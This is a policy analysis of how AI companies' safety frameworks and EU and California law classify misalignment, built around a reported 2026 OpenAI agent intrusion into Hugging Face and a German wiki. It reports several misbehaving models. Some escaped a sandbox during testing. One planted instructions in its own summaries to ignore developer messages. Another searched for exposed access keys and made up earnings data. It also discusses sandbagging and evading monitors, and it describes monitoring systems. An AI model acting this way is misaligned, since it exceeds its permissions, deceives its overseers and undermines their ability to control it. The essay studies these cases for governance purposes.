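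Outside researchers published their findings on the wiki incident on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had treated the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas it had followed a traditional security playbook for Hugging Face.

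OpenAI announced the security incident a day after connecting it to its own agents, while the event it called misalignment stayed private until outsiders exposed it. This is the clearest sign that classification affected disclosure, and the effect is the opposite of what critics of recasting would expect. Security teams have long-standing habits of warning victims and publishing findings. OpenAI had no comparable routine for misalignment, so it responded less urgently to the event it had labeled more accurately.

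However, Hugging Face lost credentials and private data and had already gone public, while nobody has shown that the wiki suffered measurable damage. These differences may also explain the delay, and two cases are too few to show how much of it the label caused. If OpenAI's records showed that it usually disclosed harmless security breaches within days, the label would be a better explanation than the difference in harm.

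In its statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Researchers can publish a property, such as a cheating rate, when a paper is ready, but an incident may have a victim who needs to know immediately. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

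OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had already signed the EU's code of practice, though, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW accepts that the wiki does not clearly fit either category.

OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". No one has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have concluded that the event was a serious incident, or it may have reported voluntarily once the story was public, so the filing doesn't establish that the Act covers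 misalignment without measurable harm.

Despite the lack of damage, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "we have seen many losses of control recently" and that the Commission took this extremely seriously (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). An event that staff could stop and clean up would not count as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, but it might under the United Nations panel's lower threshold.

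### Which gaps come from the heading

Changing one thing at a time about the Hugging Face intrusion, or about the law, separates the causes:

| Change | Effect in California | Effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The law uses the word "misalignment" but keeps its other conditions | Still excluded without an injury | Still needs a serious harm and a released model |
| The intrusion injures somebody | Reportable, if it counts as a loss of control | Meets the harm condition, but the main model is still unreleased |
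| OpenAI has already released the main model | No difference, because the law covers unreleased models too | Removes the exemption, but the harm must still be serious |
| The law covers serious unauthorised actions by a model, with or without harm | Reportable | Reportable only if the rule also covers unreleased models |

Adding the word "misalignment" to either law would have made little difference in July. The main obstacle in California's law was the harm threshold. In the EU's law, the main obstacle was the exemption for unreleased models, followed by doubt about whether the harm was serious enough.

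Classification mattered more inside OpenAI, where staff had to decide what they were looking at before any law could apply. They treated the early July activity as a security problem and restarted the tests, and treated the wiki as a research finding and kept it private. A legal deadline might not have corrected either decision, because under both laws the developer has to notice an event and is the first to judge whether it qualifies. Benifei wants the EU's AI Office to obtain access to models and run its own evaluations rather than rely on companies to report themselves.

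Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose failures of safety and security. This test would probably cover both the intrusion and the wiki, however they were classified. It would also cover many smaller events, so they would apply this wider test only where the reporting requirements are light.

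## Whether recast categories have widened back

A risk category can cover misalignment to different degrees. Drafters can name it in a definition, set a threshold for the abilities a misaligned model would need, or require evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Only that evidence would show an official whether the lift inspection agent invents visits. Between 2023 and 2026, the main documents changed in all of these ways, though some changes narrowed the categories.

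### From Bletchley to the EU code

The European documents named misalignment from the start. In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley Park summit issued a declaration attributing substantial risks to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase is clumsy, but it treats the model's aims and the user's as separate sources of risk.

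EU legislators copied the phrase into recital 110 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it imposes no duties. The binding articles don't repeat the phrase, and they classify the most capable models mainly by what they can do.

The 2025 code of practice made loss of control one of four named systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one possible source. The heading refers to an outward effect, while the model's aims appear in the explanation below it and in the code's list of ten propensities. The change came from lawmaking and expert drafting,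 not from an incident, and the concern was never removed from the text.

The phrase may have survived partly because it required little of anyone. It appeared in a declaration, a recital and a voluntary code. None of these could force a company to measure anything, although companies that sign the code use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which listed loss of control under malfunctions in both full editions. Of the two sets of documents that came from the summit, only the European set made loss of control a main category.

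### OpenAI's model autonomy category

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy came closest to misalignment, but OpenAI first wrote that it "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that can adapt and evade attempts to shut it down. OpenAI then added that a model would also need autonomy to exfiltrate its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources.

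The category had four levels. At the lowest, a model could take single steps on instruction. At the highest, Critical, it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI explained that such a model might also adapt to people trying to shut it down. But every level was defined by what a model could do, regardless of whether it had ever tried to do it. Tests for deception belonged to the persuasion category.

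OpenAI expected its list of categories to be incomplete and set up a process for finding "unknown unknowns". One source for that process was monitoring for misuse, which would do little to reveal a model that misbehaved while working for an honest user. Although the framework had no misalignment category, OpenAI described it as only one part of its safety work and mentioned alignment research as another.

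In April 2025, OpenAI split up its model autonomy category and dropped its persuasion category. One part of model autonomy, the ability to speed up AI research, became a Tracked Category. Most of the rest moved to a new group called Research Categories, for abilities that OpenAI could not yet measure rigorously or that might weaken its safeguards without directly causing severe harm.

| In the 2023 version | In the April 2025 version | OpenAI's planned or possible response |
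|---|---|---|
| AI research without human help, under autonomy | Tracked Category for self-improvement | Stronger security at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Surviving and copying itself, under autonomy | Research Category | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Long chains of actions, under autonomy | Research Category | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if a Tracked Category is High or Critical |
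| Deception, under persuasion | Research Categories for sandbagging and for undermining safeguards | Correct the test result, or make the safety argument hold up despite the behaviour |

OpenAI said the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were not mature enough. It had also adopted five criteria for tracking a category, based partly on Meta's framework. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI presented the change as resulting from experience and review, and did not cite an incident.

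OpenAI's 2025 revision of its rules weakened the response to some dangerous abilities. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not further develop a model that still scored Critical with safeguards in place, so a model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world might have halted development. Under the 2025 rules, the listed response to finding that ability is to start tracking it.

But the new text also covers what models are inclined to do. OpenAI defines sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than under real conditions) as an "ability and propensity", and uses the same words for undermining safeguards. Self-replication now includes a model that acts "at its own initiative". These additions are in the part of the framework with the weakest consequences.

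Its response to sandbagging also treats it mainly as a measurement problem. It recommends that testers either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume that the model's real ability is at the high end of what is plausible. Either step would guard against underestimating the model's ability without requiring anyone to find out why the model held back.

The exception was cybersecurity, where a High score requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasoned that a model with advanced hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company needs to manage every other risk. This is the best example of an existing risk category widening to include misalignment without an incident prompting the change. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents did escape a sandbox, but this happened during a test, which isn't obviously large-scale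 internal use.

### Legal categories in a second OpenAI document

OpenAI made loss of control a full category because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU code. The framework's definition of loss of control combines the code's wording with two items from California's definition of a catastrophic risk: evading the control of a developer or user, and autonomous acts that would be serious crimes if a human committed them.

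OpenAI writes that such risks may come from "misalignment with human intent or values", so a company's rules contained something close to the Bletchley wording two and a half years later. The wording is somewhat hasty, as OpenAI's list of sources includes self-improvement twice and leaves out power-seeking, which the EU code lists as a propensity.

OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to deceive |
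|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow tests with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on long tasks | Can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the leading experts at most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

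These tiers classify models by what they could do. The lowest tier includes, for example, a model that may underperform "when instructed", and the middle tier includes one that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Two models that are equally good at evading monitors would belong in the same tier, even if one does so only when testers reward it and the other does so every week during ordinary work. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

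In the same document, OpenAI brought back persuasion as harmful manipulation, a risk it had to address because the EU code names it. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. It set no tiers for manipulation and did not restore the pre-release tests that had once come with the category, suggesting that monitoring after release would often work better than testing beforehand.

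When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing its most serious risks. OpenAI had therefore included loss of control in the document it wrote for regulators without changing the one it used for its own decisions. The document for regulators also applies mainly to released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

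### OpenAI after the intrusion

OpenAI had some warning that its tests were missing unwanted behaviour. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the company's account of an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, during limited internal use OpenAI had seen unwanted behaviour "that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

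On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework beyond its current version, citing mainly the intrusion and Astra's hacking ability. Press coverage didn't establish which reason mattered more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the breach in its headline and Astra in its summary.

Astra alone would probably have forced a revision, because the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the document didn't say what those safeguards were. But a revision prompted only by hacking ability could have dealt entirely with security and customer vetting. The intrusion is a more likely reason for the new attention to alignment, since it showed a model misusing that ability without a criminal directing it.

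OpenAI had already changed its practice by then. It had mainly monitored internal use of its leading models and their largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new requirement extended monitoring to all such runs in training and evaluations for the most capable models. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI applied the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. The company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

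Under the new system, small detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. By accepting that cost, OpenAI has changed its practice as well as its terminology. It still chooses which models to monitor based on their capability, but it monitors what those models do.

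The next change was OpenAI's voluntary reporting scheme, introduced after outsiders exposed the German wiki incident. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, often involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

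The scheme favours disclosure even when a case's importance is uncertain, which makes it much broader than the reporting triggers in California and the EU. In one of the first six reports, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up the earnings data it could not find. Neither description mentions injuries or major damage, so a law that required reports only after serious harm would probably not have covered either case.

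On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines on what the company thought developers should document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration for now. The guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

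By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised safeguards by the stage a model had reached. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour. At release, it aims to protect against "misuse and misalignment at scale". In the 2025 rules, the firm requirement to guard against misalignment had applied to large-scale use by staff. The November document extends the concern about misalignment to use by customers.

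Three months after announcing the revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had changed its practices but had not published a new version of the framework. None appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* page. Those posts include an updated Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and an article on detecting misalignment that the company labels "Security". The November account describes safeguards and is not a new version either.

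That delay matters in California because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose, and its May version sorts models by ability. New requirements for aligned behaviour would carry more legal weight if the company added them to that framework.

### Google DeepMind's separate heading

Google DeepMind gave misalignment a heading of its own instead of waiting for another category to grow. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, all of them from before the July intrusion:

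| Version | Date | Main risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Misuse and deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Misuse, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Misuse, and a merged area for misalignment and machine-learning research |

In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) treated autonomy as a domain of dangerous capability, much as OpenAI had. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced deceptive alignment, the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. In its announcement, the company linked the update to safety commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. The update came 17 months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the company added the subject without an incident of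 that size to prompt it.

The thresholds for deceptive alignment were still based on ability. A model would reach them if it understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. A good argument for this approach is that a deceptive model might behave perfectly in tests, so a cautious developer can assume its aims are bad and ask how much damage it could do. Satya Nadella's advice to treat every model as already compromised follows the same reasoning.

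However, a developer that only assumes the worst doesn't learn which models behave badly or which training methods make them worse. Assuming the worst also gives little protection against a weak model that tends to behave badly. The lift inspection agent could falsify records long before it could evade the company's monitors.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* broadened "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment risk" and listed it beside misuse, with its own capability levels and mitigation approach. Axios made misalignment the headline of its report, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.0 also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, but defined manipulation as a capability that people could misuse. A model that manipulated its own developers would fit better under misalignment.

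The latest change is harder to interpret. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review on Substack, reports that the new version merges misalignment with machine-learning research. This makes some sense, because a misaligned model that helps build its successors could do lasting damage. But if the thresholds depend mainly on research ability, a model poor at research could receive little scrutiny for misalignment, even if it behaves badly. The review considers the update an improvement overall, partly because it adds a new set of capability levels, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

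Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on misuse, and its part on weapons includes a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Testers who want to know how much a model could help a terrorist now also have to check whether it is hiding what it can do. This widens the misuse heading slightly, because deliberate underperformance can make a capability score inaccurate. The same practical concern led METR to look for cheating.

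An autonomy heading can cover many questions about misalignment. The first threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), filed under autonomy, is "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not discovered is very unlikely. It also considers whether its safeguards would catch any remaining misalignment, and whether somebody might deliberately train a model to be misaligned.

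OpenAI had used "autonomy" for something a criminal might want, while Anthropic used it for a danger that comes from the model, so the heading a company chooses doesn't determine how much of the problem it examines. Anthropic's argument depends on claims about propensity as well as ability, and the company admits that both might change suddenly in larger models.

### American law after July

*AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that by mid-August members of Congress had demanded urgent action to understand the intrusion and prevent similar ones. The White House had also announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers what models do without being asked.

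OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which probably did not require the company to report the intrusion. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect developers across the country. The request and the bill may show that the debate has shifted, but neither widens a legal category until legislators enact the new wording.

If California's legislators lowered the harm threshold they raised in 2025, officials would hear about more events, but still only after serious damage. A duty to report unauthorised actions, even those that cause no damage, would cover the behaviour itself.

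OpenAI's policy aims after the intrusion leave both options open. OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, "preserving human control" and deciding when development should slow or stop. It also proposed voluntary standards with other leading developers, whether or not governments support them. Like the main heading in the EU code, "human control" describes an outcome, so drafters would still have to decide which signs of a model's intentions to look for before people lost control.

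### Whether recasting helped

Set out by date, the changes follow no single direction:

| Date | Document and change | Apparent cause | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Bletchley to the EU code: misalignment becomes a named source of loss of control | Law and expert drafting | Objectives, though the heading describes an effect |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 adds deceptive alignment | Review and industry commitments | Concern about objectives, measured through ability |
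| April 2025 | OpenAI splits model autonomy | Review | Propensities, but with weaker consequences |
| April 2025 | OpenAI ties misalignment safeguards to High hacking ability | Review | Concern about objectives, under an old heading |
| September 2025 | SB 53 narrows its reportable incidents | Objections to the bill | Narrowing |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 lists misalignment beside misuse | Review | Concern about objectives, measured through ability |
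| 2025–2026 | The International AI Safety Report keeps loss of control under malfunctions | None | No change |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 merges misalignment with machine-learning research | Review | Unclear; possibly narrower |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's legal framework adds loss of control | Law | Effects and abilities, with misalignment as a source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | The intrusion and Astra's hacking ability | Propensities |
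| September 2026 | OpenAI begins reporting misalignment voluntarily | Public exposure of the wiki incident | Propensities, under their own name |
| November 2026 | OpenAI lists misalignment beside misuse for released models | Probably the summer's incidents | Propensities, in practice but not yet in the main framework |

Most of the changes before July 2026 came from reviews and legislation, so incidents were not necessary to get misalignment into official documents. But those changes mainly added definitions and tests of ability. OpenAI began requiring evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which involves expensive monitoring, only after the intrusion.

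The cyber heading probably helped with that last step. It already had a threshold and a requirement to halt, so OpenAI had to act on evidence of Astra's hacking ability, and it did so partly by monitoring what the model did. The Research Categories described misalignment more directly but imposed no comparable duty on anyone. This is reasonable support for people who recast the risk on purpose, since an established heading that requires action may be more useful than a more accurate one that doesn't.

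But much of the later content was put under new headings, not added to the old categories. Google DeepMind created a misalignment category, and OpenAI's reporting scheme has "misalignment" in its title. Recasting may have made officials and managers more comfortable with the subject beforehand, but these documents can't show that it did.

Incidents alone also seem unlikely to have been enough. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs in May and early July, but these led to no new public rule. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI reported in September took place the previous October, although the company may have noticed it only later. The major changes came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and outside researchers exposed the wiki, so publicity may have mattered more than the incidents themselves.

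Google DeepMind is a partial comparison because its agents did not carry out the intrusion. If a public incident at one company were enough to change the whole industry's rules, Google DeepMind's next framework should require more evidence of what models tend to do. It lists no version newer than April's, but that could reflect its schedule, since earlier versions were seven to nine months apart.

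OpenAI's promised revision would be more informative. If it sets a threshold for unauthorised behaviour within the cyber category, that category will have fully widened. If it moves that behaviour to a separate category and keeps the cyber category for human attackers, recasting will have been at most a temporary measure. A researcher with access to the drafts could also check whether they included the alignment requirements before July. That check would separate the influence of the heading from that of the intrusion better than the published versions can.
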